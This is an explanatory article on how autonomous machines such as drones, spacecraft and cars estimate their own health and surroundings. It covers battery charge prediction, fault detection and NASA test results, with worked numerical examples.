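# How autonomous machines monitor themselves and their surroundings, and why they must also adapt

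## What does it mean for a machine to be aware of itself and its surroundings?

Autonomous machines carry out tasks without a person directing each step. Drones, spacecraft, mobile robots and driverless cars all do so to some degree. A human pilot who feels an engine run rough or sees ice on a wing adjusts for it. A machine working alone needs sensors and software to do the same, and engineers use the word "awareness" for the estimates these produce. *Self-awareness* is a machine's working estimate of its own condition and abilities, such as how much charge the battery holds, whether a motor has failed, and how steeply the vehicle can still climb. *Environmental awareness* is its working estimate of the outside conditions that affect it, including deliberate interference such as a false satellite navigation signal. Neither term implies that the machine is conscious.

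In *Self-Aware Vehicles* (2016), the NASA researchers Gregory, Leonard and Scotti gave one of the fuller definitions. By their definition, a self-aware aircraft or spacecraft keeps track of its own condition and of what is happening around it, and can judge what it is able to do now and what it will be able to do later. It also understands its mission objectives and can make decisions, under uncertainty, about whether it will achieve them.

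A machine's internal state is easily confused with its capability. A drone's motor temperature, say 95 °C, is part of its state. Software needs a model of how motors overheat to turn that temperature into an estimate of capability, such as that the drone can hold full thrust for only two more minutes. Software also has to compare readings with the mission, because a 30 percent charge may be plenty for a one-kilometer trip but far too little for a twenty-kilometer one. Karl Reichard of Pennsylvania State University divided the subject similarly, into mission objectives, internal awareness (the platform's health and capability) and external awareness (supplies, collaborators and threats).

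Deciding differs from estimating, and engineers disagree about whether it is part of awareness. NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) puts sensing, monitoring and anomaly detection under "Situation and Self Awareness", and fault response and adaptation under a separate heading, "Reasoning and Acting". That split matches how the field developed. According to Figueroa and Walker, in *Integrated System Health Management (ISHM) and Autonomy*, engineers traditionally worked on health management (detecting, diagnosing and predicting faults) separately from planning and mission execution.

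*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) proposes an architecture that again covers both a machine's surroundings, called the World, and its own hardware, software and stored knowledge, called the Self. A "self-awareness" function checks the conditions the machine needs to keep operating, and when one lapses, it picks goals that could restore that condition. For example, a car whose charge drops below a critical level acquires the goal of recharging.

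Defining self-awareness narrowly, as an estimate and nothing more, leaves whether it helps a machine as a question of fact. A definition that included making good decisions would settle that question without evidence, because a machine that failed to respond to a fault would not count as self-aware.

### From a reading to a forecast

Psychologists studied situation awareness in pilots and air traffic controllers before engineers wanted it in machines. Mica Endsley's model, the best known, has three levels: perception (picking up the relevant facts), comprehension (working out what they mean for the goal at hand) and projection (forecasting what will probably happen next). The US Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015) applied the model to teams of people and autonomous systems while Endsley was the service's chief scientist.

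A hypothetical delivery drone is four kilometers from base with half its battery used. Its voltage sensor reads 14.3 volts (perception). A healthy battery at this charge and load should give 14.8, so the software infers that the battery is weak and has perhaps 45 watt-hours of usable energy left (comprehension). Flying home at 10 meters per second would take 400 seconds and, at 500 watts, use about 56 watt-hours, so the drone will come down about three quarters of a kilometer short of base (projection).

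Each level can be wrong even when the one below it is right. An accurate voltage reading may lead to a mistaken inference, because cold also lowers a battery's voltage, and a cold battery recovers as it warms. The forecast may also be wrong despite a correct inference if the wind changes on the way back. More accurate sensors would not prevent either error.

Endsley's levels remain a convenient way to sort failures, but the model has critics. *Autonomous Horizons* (Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues, 2019), the Air Force's follow-up volume, describes a rival account from the psychologist Ulric Neisser, in which perception is a loop. A person's expectations direct where they look, and what they find revises those expectations. A machine can likewise act to gather data instead of waiting for it. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte,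 Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020) cites a proposal that automated cars should occasionally perform "self-characterization" maneuvers to find out what they can still do. The drone could similarly climb hard for two seconds and measure how far the voltage sags.

### The conditions a machine is built for

Every forecast of this kind rests on assumptions that hold only within limits. A machine's *operating envelope* is the range of speeds, loads, weather and other conditions within which its designers intend it to work. A drone's envelope, for example, might include winds up to 12 meters per second. For automated driving, engineers also write an *operational design domain*, or ODD, which lists the conditions in which an automated system is meant to operate. Nolte and colleagues quote a definition from the standards body SAE that covers environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions,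 along with the traffic or road features that must be present or absent. A robotaxi's ODD might be "mapped city streets, daylight, no snow".

Nolte and colleagues describe an ODD as an attempt to turn an open world, where almost anything can happen, into a closed one governed by stated assumptions. This never fully succeeds, because the assumptions may be false and the boundaries are vague, such as how much drizzle counts as rain. A vehicle therefore has to estimate how close it is to its limits and how likely it is to cross them. Even a car with a duplicate of every sensor, computer and actuator would have to monitor its ODD, they argue, because duplicates protect against failed components but not against conditions nobody designed for.

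The limits also change. A car whose rear camera fails can safely handle fewer situations than before, even though its documented ODD is the same. *Autonomous Horizons*, a slide presentation by Zacharias that preceded the 2019 volume, includes a warning from the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, that operating boundaries depend on the situation, may evolve, and may violate the original design assumptions.

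Zacharias and colleagues count missing self-awareness and missing environmental awareness among the barriers to trust in autonomous systems, along with opaque reasoning, awkward communication and a lack of joint training. They argue that a component failure, a harsh environment or an attack can degrade performance without the system detecting it, so that the system reports too much confidence in its answer when it is outside its operating limits. For example, a range calculator that assumes clean propellers will return the same figure, with the same narrow margin of error, when ice coats the blades, because nothing in the calculation depends on ice. An operator who relies on that figure trusts the machine too much, and one who has been misled by it may stop using the machine where it works well. This is an argument about design, and only tests can show how overconfident a given machine is.

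The 2015 volume had already criticized "brittle" automation that works only when its preset assumptions about the world hold. It recommended that systems assess the health of their software as well as their hardware. Software should track how stale and reliable its data are and check for violations of the assumptions behind its design.

### Residuals, thresholds and two kinds of error

A *runtime monitor* is software that makes such checks, testing during operation whether a stated condition still holds. Some conditions, such as "wind below 12 meters per second", need only a direct reading, while others need a prediction to compare the reading with. The *residual* is a sensor's reading minus the value predicted by a model or another sensor. The drone's battery, at 14.3 volts against a predicted 14.8, has a residual of minus 0.5 volts. *Self-awareness in intelligent vehicles* (2020) bases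 its idea of an anomaly on the same comparison. A vehicle predicts its next state from the last one, then estimates whether its observations fit that prediction.

A residual is almost never exactly zero, because sensors are noisy and models are approximate. Engineers therefore choose a *threshold*, the size of residual above which the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor can still raise an alarm when there is no problem (a *false alarm*) or fail to raise one when there is (a *missed detection*).

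Suppose the drone's monitor makes one check per flight. With a healthy battery the voltage shortfall averages zero, and with a weak battery it averages 0.5 volts. In both cases random error scatters the readings in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15 volts. The curves overlap, and the results for three thresholds are these:

| Alarm if voltage falls short by more than | False alarms per 1,000 flights with a healthy battery | Missed detections per 100 flights with a weak battery |
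|---|---|---|
| 0.2 V | 91 | 2 |
| 0.3 V | 23 | 9 |
| 0.4 V | 4 | 25 |

Raising the threshold removes false alarms but lets more weak batteries through, and lowering it does the opposite. No setting removes both errors, because a healthy battery and a weak one can both show a shortfall of 0.3 volts.

The engineer can reduce both errors at once only by reducing the overlap between the curves, which takes a better sensor, a better model or more data. Averaging four readings halves the scatter if their errors are independent, and a threshold of 0.25 volts then gives fewer than one error of either kind per thousand flights. But four readings take longer than one, and a drone that is losing power may not have the time. Averaging also helps much less if the readings share a cause of error, such as a badly calibrated sensor.

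The rarer a fault is, the larger the share of alarms that are false. If only one flight in a hundred has a weak battery, a thousand flights at the 0.2-volt threshold produce about 90 false alarms and 10 correct ones. About nine in ten alarms are therefore false, even though the monitor catches nearly every weak battery.

The design of the monitor depends on how the drone will respond to an alarm, because statistics alone cannot determine where to set the threshold. If the drone diverts to a landing pad two streets away, a false alarm delays it by a few minutes and a low threshold makes sense. If the only response is to cut the motors and open a parachute over a city, false alarms are themselves dangerous.

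### What the machine can do about it

A machine can respond to a condition it detects in two broad ways. A *fallback* is a response, such as stopping or landing, that designers prepare in advance for when normal operation cannot continue. *Adaptation* means changing the plan, the goal, the sensors the machine relies on, or the control law (the rule that turns measurements into motor commands) to suit the condition.

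Nolte and colleagues want an automated car to have both a fast fallback layer and the ability to make finer adjustments. Tactical decisions, such as whether to overtake, can take seconds, which is too slow for a critical failure, so the fallback layer may have to handle those failures. But a car that can only switch between normal driving and a degraded mode would have difficulty making finer adjustments. If E is the set of actions that are acceptably safe in the surroundings, and S is the set that the vehicle can still perform properly in its present condition, the vehicle should choose only from E ∩ S, the actions that belong to both. In their example, a car with no sensor coverage to its rear should avoid changing lanes, but it can still drive straight through an intersection and continue its mission.

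Awareness lets a machine identify which of its actions are no longer available, but it does not add new ones. The range of actions a machine starts with depends on what its designers built, so the 2019 Air Force volume treats flexibility as a separate requirement, while situation awareness appears among its conditions for trust. *Task flexibility* is the ability to change task or goal as the mission and situation require, as when a surveillance drone switches to jamming. *Peer flexibility* is the ability to act as subordinate, equal or supervisor toward people and other machines. For example, the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system takes control only if the pilot does not respond to its warnings, and hands control back afterwards. *Cognitive flexibility* is the ability to change the method used for a task, either on the spot or through learning.

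Zacharias and colleagues hold that flexibility depends on both proficiency and trust. People will allow a machine more freedom to change its behavior once they have reason to trust it, and one reason is that it can detect when a situation exceeds its abilities. Awareness therefore helps people trust a machine to adapt, but even a machine with excellent awareness may have only one task and one way of doing it.

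When one part fails, the adaptation can happen elsewhere in the vehicle, or even in another vehicle. *Health Awareness in Systems of Multiple Autonomous Aerospace Vehicles* describes how raw sensor data leads, through diagnosis and prognosis, to decisions at several layers. For the delivery drone, the power system could limit the current, the vehicle could land early, or the fleet could send a second drone for the parcel. In *Model-Based On-Board Decision Making for Autonomous Aircraft*, Schumann, Mahadevan and colleagues say that an uncrewed aircraft must use its health data to plan and carry out contingency actions. Their software searches for safe plans that interrupt the mission as little as possible.

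Not every machine has such software, and awareness is less useful to a machine that cannot adapt. Information can improve an outcome only by changing some choice, so if the drone is programmed only to continue its route, a correct forecast does not change where it comes down. The forecast may still help if the warning reaches an operator who has the time and means to act, or if people who read the flight log replace the same model of battery across the rest of the fleet.

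## How does a machine know how much its battery can still deliver?

Predicting whether a drone will reach base requires knowing how much energy is left in its battery, which no sensor on the drone measures. A float can show how much fuel is left in a tank because the tank's size is fixed, but a battery's capacity shrinks with age and use. The energy it can deliver also depends on its temperature and on how much power the motors draw. Kulkarni, Schumann and Roychoudhury conclude in *On-board Battery Monitoring and Prognostics for Electric-Propulsion Aircraft* that these effects make a simple "battery gauge" impossible. Designers cannot compensate with a large reserve because batteries store too little energy for their weight.

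*State of charge* is the charge left in a battery as a share of its usable capacity. *State of health* compares its present capacity with its capacity when new. A pack rated at 10 ampere-hours (Ah) can supply 10 amperes for one hour. If age has cut its capacity to 8 Ah, its state of health is 80 percent, even when fully charged. Aging also raises a battery's internal resistance, which can matter more than lost capacity to a machine that needs bursts of power.

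Voltage is easy to measure, and it tracks charge closely in a rested battery but less closely in flight. Hogge, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of Two Battery Prognostic Applications used by Two Octocopters*, explain that the voltage at the terminals reflects the charge at the surface of the electrodes, which lags behind the charge stored deeper in the cell. Under heavy load the surface charge runs down and the voltage sags, then recovers when the battery rests. During a steady discharge, the voltage drops quickly at first, then declines slowly until it collapses at a "knee". The knee comes after about 90 percent of the charge has gone, so a first warning at that point would come late.

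### Counting current and checking it against voltage

The simplest estimate, called coulomb counting, starts from a known charge and subtracts whatever flows out:

state of charge now = state of charge at start − (current × time) ÷ capacity

A current sensor that reads 0.5 amperes too low will miss 0.25 Ah in 30 minutes. In a 10 Ah pack that is 2.5 percent of a full charge, and the error grows for as long as the sensor runs. A wrong capacity value can cause a larger error, which counting charge alone cannot reveal. If the pack has aged to 8 Ah but the software still assumes 10 Ah, the software will report 50 percent charge after the motors have drawn 5 Ah from a full pack, when only 37.5 percent remains.

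Voltage provides a check, once a model allows for the load. Engineers commonly use an *equivalent circuit*, which in its simplest form is an ideal voltage source in series with a resistor. The source's *open-circuit voltage*, the voltage a battery shows after a long rest, depends on charge. Under load:

terminal voltage = open-circuit voltage − current × resistance

Suppose a six-cell pack is low on charge, with an open-circuit voltage of 21.0 volts, and the motors draw 40 amperes. A newer pack with a resistance of 30 milliohms loses 1.2 volts and delivers 19.8 volts, while an aged pack with 60 milliohms loses 2.4 volts and delivers 18.6 volts. If the aircraft needs at least 19.2 volts, only the newer pack can sustain that current, even though both have the same state of charge. The aged pack could still supply up to 30 amperes without falling below the limit, which might be enough to cruise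 but not to climb.

Motors also need a certain amount of power, which is voltage multiplied by current, so a pack with a lower voltage has to supply more current. The newer pack delivers 792 watts. To match that at 18.4 volts, the aged pack would have to supply about 43 amperes, which would drain it faster.

A battery's voltage takes seconds or minutes to sag and recover when the load changes, and a single resistor, which responds instantly, can't reproduce that delay. Bole, Daigle and Gorospe, in *Online Prediction of Battery Discharge and Estimation of Parasitic Loads* (2014), modeled the battery packs of a NASA research aircraft as a circuit of six components. One large capacitor represents the stored charge, and smaller capacitors and resistors reproduce the delays. They fitted the circuit to data from two kinds of laboratory discharge. The first drew so little current that it took about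 50 hours, which isolated the relationship between charge and open-circuit voltage. The second drew current in pulses, which revealed the resistances and delays.

### Combining the two in a filter

A *Kalman filter* combines current counting with the voltage reading. At each step it updates the charge estimate from the measured current, predicts the terminal voltage from the circuit model, and uses the difference between the predicted and measured voltages to correct the estimate. The size of the correction depends on how uncertain the model and the sensor are.

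For example, the count might give a charge of 60 percent with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the voltage alone 52 percent with a standard deviation of 3. If the two errors are independent, the filter weights each figure by the inverse of its variance, so the count gets a weight of 9/25 and the voltage 16/25. The combined estimate is 54.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, which is smaller than that of either figure alone.

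The basic Kalman filter assumes straight-line relationships, which batteries do not have. Bole and colleagues therefore used an unscented Kalman filter, which runs a few carefully chosen trial values through the battery model and calculates a new average and spread from the results. A particle filter instead uses many random trial values, which can represent more irregular uncertainty but need more computing.

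Bole and colleagues say that such filters are much less susceptible than coulomb counting to a wrong starting value or a faulty measurement. The correction still depends on an accurate circuit model. If the software assumes a resistance of 30 milliohms for a pack whose resistance has risen to 60 with age, then at 40 amperes the measured voltage will be 1.2 volts below the prediction, and the filter will treat much of that gap as missing charge.

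### From charge to flying time

A pilot or autopilot needs an estimate of how many minutes of flight remain, so the software simulates the rest of the flight, drawing power from the model battery until its voltage falls to a set limit. Bole and colleagues set the limit at 17 volts per pack, compared with 21 volts when full, because discharging the cells further could damage them or cause a catastrophic failure.

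The power comes from the flight plan and a model of the aircraft:

power = speed × (drag + weight × sine of climb angle + mass × acceleration) ÷ efficiency

With the values Bole and colleagues fitted to their 21.5-kilogram aircraft, level flight takes about 1,260 watts at 23 meters per second and about 1,920 watts at 29. Flying 26 percent faster therefore takes about 50 percent more power.

They allowed for 30 percent more or less power than the model predicted. On a sample flight of about 13 minutes, the measured power sometimes went outside those bounds during takeoff and landing, but only briefly, so the total energy used stayed well inside them.

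An electrical fault can also drain the battery in a way the flight plan does not account for. Sensors on the aircraft measure the current leaving the batteries and the current reaching the motors. The two should match, so a persistent difference indicates an extra load, which the software estimates and adds to the forecast.

### NASA's tests of a two-minute warning

In *Verification of a Remaining Flying Time Prediction System for Small Electric Aircraft* (2015), Hogge, Bole and colleagues tested the whole prediction system on the same aircraft, a one-third-scale model of the Edge 540T aerobatic plane. They tied it down in a chamber at NASA's Langley Research Center so that they could run its batteries down repeatedly without risking a crash, and an operator worked the throttle to imitate a flight.

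The team set 30 percent charge as the lowest safe level, and the software had to raise an alarm two minutes before the weakest battery reached it. Over at least 20 runs, the alarm could be late in at most 10 percent and more than a minute early in at most 10 percent. After each run, the team let the batteries rest for about an hour and worked out the final charge from the resting voltage. The software's estimate had to be within 5 percent of that figure in at least 90 percent of cases.

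In some runs, the team connected a resistor to simulate an electrical fault. In one of these, the software overestimated the remaining time until it detected the extra load about five minutes in, then immediately lowered its estimate.

The alarm fell outside its window in only one of the 26 runs. With four batteries per run, the team checked 104 charge estimates, and one was off by more than 5 percent. The system passed both tests, although 26 runs is a small sample. A system that met the alarm target in exactly 90 percent of runs would miss at most once in 26 runs about a quarter of the time.

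The alarm result did not hold up. Hogge, Bole and colleagues later reported in a journal paper, *Verification of Prognostic Algorithms to Predict Remaining Flying Time*, that they had used the wrong battery capacities. They had fitted them to data from high-current runs, in which the battery is far from equilibrium, when they should have used a slow discharge. They recalculated the results and added ten runs made after a one-year gap, when the packs had aged.

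| | 2014 runs, as first reported | 2014 and 2015 runs, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 26 | 36 |
| Alarms too late | 1 | 1 |
| Alarms too early | 0 | 13 |
| Charge estimates off by more than 5 percent | 1 of 104 | 4 of 144 |

The system still met the requirement on late alarms, the one that protects the aircraft, but it failed the requirement on early alarms by a wide margin. The last eight runs were the worst. Hogge and colleagues suspect aging, since the packs were approaching the 20 percent capacity loss that the manufacturer treats as end of life. The circuit model doesn't account for aging unless someone updates its values, so the team began remeasuring each battery's capacity after every ten recharges.

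The charge estimates look much better than the alarms, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. A slow discharge measures capacity well but resistance poorly, so the team adjusted the resistance by trial and error until the estimated charge stayed level while the battery rested after a run. The team checked the estimate against the resting voltage, and this tuning makes it easier for the two to agree. The alarm test would not reveal an error in the estimate itself, because the team timed each alarm against the moment when the *estimated* charge crossed 30 percent.

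The chamber runs on the ground used less energy than real flight. When the team raised the propeller speed, the motor overheated because a tied-down aircraft gets too little cooling air.

The group then tested the alarm in the air. *Flight Tests of a Remaining Flying Time Prediction System* describes a series in which the pilot switched on a simulated powertrain fault in half of the tests, and the software had to detect it with no signal that it was on. *Remaining Flying Time Prediction Implementing Battery Prognostics Framework for Electric UAV's*, by Kulkarni, Hogge and Quach, discusses around ten flights and puts the typical prediction error within 20 percent. It does not report how many alarms met the requirement, so the ground runs remain the better evidence.

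### Newer estimates for drones and air taxis

Much recent work replaces the hand-fitted circuit model with machine learning. Errors of 2 or 3 percent are now common on batteries left out of training, though the tests are fairly narrow.

In *nBMS, a Neuromorphic Battery Management System*, Dikmen (2026) estimated state of charge for 22 cells that had been put through repeated simulated air-taxi missions of takeoff, cruise and landing in a laboratory. On five cells held out of training, a conventional neural network had a typical error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for Dikmen's low-power network, which fits on an inexpensive chip. When Dikmen rotated which cells were held out, the low-power network did better, with an error of 2.8 points compared with 3.2. On a separate set of car-battery data, adding sensor noise equal to 5 percent of each input's range raised the low-power network's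 error almost fourfold, to about 10 points.

State of health is harder to study, because measuring a pack's capacity requires discharging it fully, which wears it. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Battery State-of-health Prediction for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Predictive Maintenance*, ran 631 experiments on eight small drone packs, measured capacity after every tenth experiment and interpolated between the measurements. Their model used voltage, current and throttle, but not temperature, because an extra sensor would add weight. With prior training on a second, larger type of battery, the model's mean error was 2.26 percent, though this was measured on only one unseen pack. Without that training, the error was 3.47 percent.

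A model trained under one set of operating conditions can also give wrong estimates under another. *A Lightweight Transfer Learning-Based State-of-Health Monitoring* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) shows that cruise time, charging current and temperature change both the shape of an air-taxi battery's voltage curve and how fast the battery ages. The paper's method adapts an existing model using a few measured capacities from the new conditions and many voltage records without capacity measurements. Its error was 28 to 88 percent lower than that of five other methods.

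Once a battery is in service, there may be no way to check an estimate of its charge. *Nested State and Degradation Estimation of a Satellite Battery with In-flight Data* (2025) applied a filter to about 5,000 simulated charge cycles, for which the true charge was known, and the error in the charge estimate shrank over time. Filtering for charge alone worked less well on data from the real satellite, where the true charge was unknown even at the start.

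### Why the future load often matters most

An accurate state of charge can still lead to a poor forecast of flying time. In the NASA group's circuit model, predictions were more sensitive to changes in future load than to random errors in the model. Hogge and colleagues cite earlier work that set those errors to zero without significant effect.

A 10 Ah pack with 3 Ah left above its reserve will last six minutes at an average of 30 amperes. If the state-of-charge estimate is off by 3 percentage points, or 0.3 Ah, the pack will last 5.4 or 6.6 minutes instead. If the load is 30 percent higher or lower than expected, it will last 4.6 or 8.6 minutes. Near the end, the charge error has the larger effect. With 0.6 Ah left, the expected time is 1.2 minutes, and the same 0.3 Ah error adds or removes 0.6 minutes.

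Wind and piloting are two of the main unknowns. In NASA's early flights, the alarms came too late because the pilot flew faster in gusts and had trouble trimming the aircraft. To correct for this, the team multiplied the speed in the drag calculation by 1.09, which by the formula above adds about 15 percent to the power needed at 23 meters per second. Ice also raises the power needed, as a later section explains.

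A cold battery's voltage sags because its internal resistance is higher, and a model fitted in a warm laboratory will make wrong forecasts from that sag. Hogge and colleagues fitted their model only at 30 °C. *Remaining Discharge Energy Prediction for Lithium-Ion Batteries Over Broad Current Ranges* (2024) predicted remaining energy to within 3 percent at four points of a simulated air-taxi flight, but that result also comes from a warm test, at 25 °C.

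Heat also limits how much power a battery can deliver, and landing may be the hardest part of an air taxi's flight for the battery. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Lithium-Ion Battery Power Capability for eVTOL Aircraft* (2025) used a hypothetical flight in which takeoff and landing each draw more than three times the cruising current. It calculated the greatest power the battery could supply for a further stretch of cruise with the aircraft still able to land safely. That maximum fell during the flight, and calculations that left out either the battery's temperature limit or an emergency landing overstated it.

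### Setting a reserve from the spread

Suppose that a drone needs 10 minutes to get home and its software predicts 12 minutes of flying time. If the prediction errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a minute, the chance that the battery runs out on the way is about 3 in 100,000. With a standard deviation of two minutes, it is 16 percent. A rule such as "turn back with two minutes to spare" can therefore be very safe or reckless, depending on how much the prediction errors vary. Keeping the risk to 1 in 1,000 requires a margin of about 1.5 minutes with the smaller standard deviation and about 6.2 minutes with the larger one.

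This calculation needs a realistic spread, but many methods return only a single number. *A Hybrid Probabilistic Battery Health Management Approach for Robust Inspection Drone Operations* (2024) predicts a drone's voltage at the end of discharge along with two kinds of uncertainty, one from natural variation in the data and one from gaps in what the model has learned. The spread still leaves out any source of error that nobody modeled. For example, NASA's bounds of 30 percent on motor power would not have covered the error from an outdated value for battery capacity.

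Bole and colleagues argue that even a very uncertain forecast can show with high confidence whether a flight plan is safe. The aircraft can continue if the battery would stay above its limit under the heaviest plausible load, and the plan has to change if the battery would fall below that limit under even the lightest. Only the cases in between require a judgment about risk, or a new plan that uses less energy.

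For NASA's flight tests, Kulkarni and colleagues accepted forecasts up to 40 percent below the true remaining time but none above it. The 30 percent charge limit was a separate reserve, large enough for two aborted landings, and the team checked it in ground tests after the aircraft overran on landing. But Hogge and colleagues point out that alarms that come too early lead to shorter, more frequent flights, and each extra takeoff and landing is another chance to lose the aircraft.

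## How does a machine find out that one of its parts has failed?

The error caused by an aging battery grows gradually, but a motor, valve or altimeter can fail in an instant and may go on producing plausible numbers. Software detects such failures by comparing the part's behavior with that of a second copy or with a prediction of how a healthy part would behave.

*Adaptive and Online Health Monitoring System for Autonomous Aircraft*, by Mokhtar, Bayo and colleagues, describes two ways to detect a failed sensor. With *hardware redundancy*, software compares several identical sensors and rejects a reading that disagrees with the majority. If one of three altimeters reads 80 meters while the others read 50 and 51, the software discards the 80. With only two altimeters, it could detect a disagreement but not tell which one was wrong. *Analytical redundancy* replaces the spare sensors with a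 mathematical model, and the software checks the residual, which is the difference between the sensor's reading and the model's prediction. Spare sensors add cost, weight and power demand, so models are attractive for small aircraft.

Voting works only if the copies fail independently. If three altimeters each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a flight, two or more will fail on about 3 flights in a million. If a bug in their shared software also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disabling all three, the figure rises to about 103 in a million, and a fourth identical altimeter would hardly lower it. The faulty altimeters may even give the same wrong reading, in which case the vote raises no alarm. Ice can also block several airspeed probes at once, as the next section describes. Sensors that work on different physical principles are less likely to share a cause of failure.

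One common model-based design runs a bank of Kalman filters, one for the healthy aircraft and one for each failure that engineers have thought of, and calculates which fits the data best. Mokhtar and colleagues point out that this design doesn't detect damage that matches none of the failure models. Their own system instead learns patterns of normal flight and looks for a drop in a health score when a familiar pattern recurs. But when the data match no stored pattern, that part of the system stores a new one and reports no deviation, so it could miss a fault that makes the flight look unfamiliar.

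### One damaged propeller, step by step

A hypothetical 2-kilogram drone hovers on four rotors, each carrying a quarter of its weight, or 4.9 newtons. *SLAM-Based Navigation and Fault Resilience in a Surveillance Quadcopter* (2025) gives the usual model of a rotor:

thrust = *k* × (rotor speed)²

The constant *k* depends on the propeller. If a broken tip cuts the front-left rotor's *k* by 20 percent, that rotor produces about 1 newton less thrust at the same speed.

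The software predicts a steady hover from the rotor speeds, but the motion sensors show the drone accelerating downward at 0.5 meters per second squared while its left side and nose drop. If the rotor is 15 centimeters to the left and 15 centimeters ahead of the drone's center, and the drone's moment of inertia is 0.02 kilogram square meters, the roll and pitch residuals are each about 7.4 radians per second squared.

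The autopilot soon speeds up the damaged rotor, and the drone may level out. A monitor that checked only whether the drone was level would then miss the fault. But the residual remains, because the model predicts that a healthy drone would tip the other way at those rotor speeds.

Suppose random error in the roll residual has a standard deviation of 1.5, and the engineer sets the threshold at 4.5. A healthy drone will cross the threshold in about 0.27 percent of readings, or roughly once every four seconds at 100 readings per second. Requiring five crossings in a row almost eliminates these false alarms if the errors are independent, and it delays detection by only about 0.05 seconds. Waiting half a second would give the software more evidence, but an uncorrected drone would have rolled more than 50 degrees by then.

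The next step is to isolate the faulty part. A weak front-left rotor lowers the left side and the nose, while a weak rear-right rotor lowers the right side and the tail. Each rotor has a different pair of signs, so the software can identify the damaged rotor if there is only one. A parcel that slid forward and to the left would tilt the drone the same way as a weak front-left rotor, but it would not reduce the total thrust, so the sinking helps to distinguish the two. A heavier parcel would confuse that check because it would also make the drone sink. *A Unified Statistical Framework for Multicopter Propeller Damage Diagnosis* (2026) lists changes in payload among the conditions that can degrade model-based detection, along with changes in flight regime and forces that the model omits.

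The size of the residual shows how much the drone can still do. At 80 percent of its normal *k*, the damaged rotor must spin 12 percent faster to hold the hover. If a healthy rotor can produce at most 9.8 newtons, this one can produce 7.8, and the other three must be held to 7.8 too for the drone to climb without tipping or turning. The drone's greatest upward acceleration therefore falls by 40 percent, from 9.8 to 5.9 meters per second squared.

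*Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems* (2026) simulates rotor damage and finds that a damaged drone that can still hover can become unstable during demanding maneuvers. It also finds an early warning, called critical slowing down, in which a system near instability takes longer to recover from small disturbances. This warning appears in hover, so a drone might detect the danger without attempting the risky maneuver.

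A motor that stops completely is easier to notice but harder to compensate for, because the three remaining rotors cannot fully control the drone. In flight tests for *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025), software detected a stopped motor, changed the control method and kept the drone within 0.34 meters of a figure-eight path while it flew at 1 meter per second.

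Slight blade damage is harder to detect. In *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection*, Khushiyant (2026) tested a detection method on vibration patterns from 18 real flights of a six-rotor drone with 5 or 10 percent blade damage. With the threshold set for a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the method caught 93 percent of significant damage and 81 percent of subtle damage. An undamaged drone running this check every second would average three false alarms a minute. Combining the evidence over each flight caught every fault with an overall accuracy of 94 percent, and all the errors were false alarms. Waiting for evidence from the whole flight matters little for a chipped blade that a technician will replace after landing.

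Khushiyant also estimated how severe the damage was. The method's 90 percent intervals contained the true severity 92 to 100 percent of the time, so they were slightly wider than necessary. The method separated healthy from damaged rotors even better on a different, four-rotor drone, but only after Khushiyant refitted part of the model to it.

### Diagnosing a spacecraft from its commands

A spacecraft has many more parts than a drone, and sensors cover only some of them. In May 1999, NASA let an artificial intelligence system called Remote Agent operate Deep Space 1, a probe built to test new technology. Remote Agent's diagnostic software, Livingstone, worked out which parts had failed. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000) explain how in *Remote Agent Experiment*.

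Engineers modeled each component for Livingstone as a list of possible modes. A switch's modes, for example, included on, off, stuck on and stuck off. The models used rough categories, such as "high" or "low" current, instead of exact values. Whenever Remote Agent issued a command, Livingstone predicted which categories of reading should follow. If the readings did not match, it searched for the most likely combination of modes that could explain all of them.

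Suppose Remote Agent commands a camera to switch off, but the switch's position sensor still reads "on" and current still flows. A stuck switch would explain both readings with one failure. If the switch had worked, both sensors would have to be faulty. If each failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance and they are independent, the stuck switch is about a thousand times more likely. If the current has fallen to zero and only the position sensor reads "on", that sensor is more likely to have failed than the switch, because a stuck switch would mean the current sensor had failed too.

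Every component model also had an "unknown" mode, which was consistent with any behavior. Unlike the bank of filters that Mokhtar and colleagues criticize, Livingstone could therefore infer that a part had failed in a way nobody had foreseen. It could infer little about how to repair such a part.

The team could not count on real failures occurring during the test, so it fed the software false readings to simulate four:

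| Simulated failure | What Remote Agent did |
|---|---|
| Camera stuck on | Tried repeatedly to switch it off, then made a new plan with the camera left on |
| Electronics unit not communicating | Reset the unit |
| Failed sensor | Blamed the sensor, not the device it measured |
| Thruster valve stuck closed | Switched to a different set of thrusters |

*Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), from JPL, the NASA laboratory that ran the mission, reports that the software handled all four tests. In the thruster test, the software used the error in the spacecraft's orientation to narrow the fault to two valves, but it could not identify which one had stuck. A diagnosis only has to be precise enough to choose a response, and here the same change of thrusters worked for either valve.

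The team had chosen and rehearsed these faults on the ground, so they are weak evidence of how Livingstone would cope with an unexpected one. Two unexpected faults did occur, both in software. On the second day, Remote Agent failed to shut down the ion engine because two parts of its program were each waiting for the other. The bug had not appeared in about 3,000 runs on Earth. Livingstone's models covered hardware, and engineers traced the bug from data the spacecraft sent back.

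During the second part of the experiment, a message carrying an important reading never reached Remote Agent, so its estimate of the engine's state became wrong. The error was harmless. Bernard and colleagues never found out why the message disappeared, but they note that resending the readings at intervals would have avoided the problem. A monitor needs to check a reading's age as well as its content.

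### A broken sensor or a wrong assumption?

The Japanese company ispace lost its Hakuto-R lander on the Moon in April 2023 because software rejected a correct altitude. According to ispace (2023), the lander crossed a crater rim about 3 kilometers high on its way to the landing site, and its measured altitude rose sharply. The software had a filter that discarded any altitude too far from its own estimate, so it treated the jump as a sensor fault and ignored the altitude readings from then on.

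When the software's altitude estimate reached zero, the lander was still about 5 kilometers up. It kept descending at less than 1 meter per second until it ran out of fuel, then fell. SpaceNews reports that it hit the surface at more than 100 meters per second.

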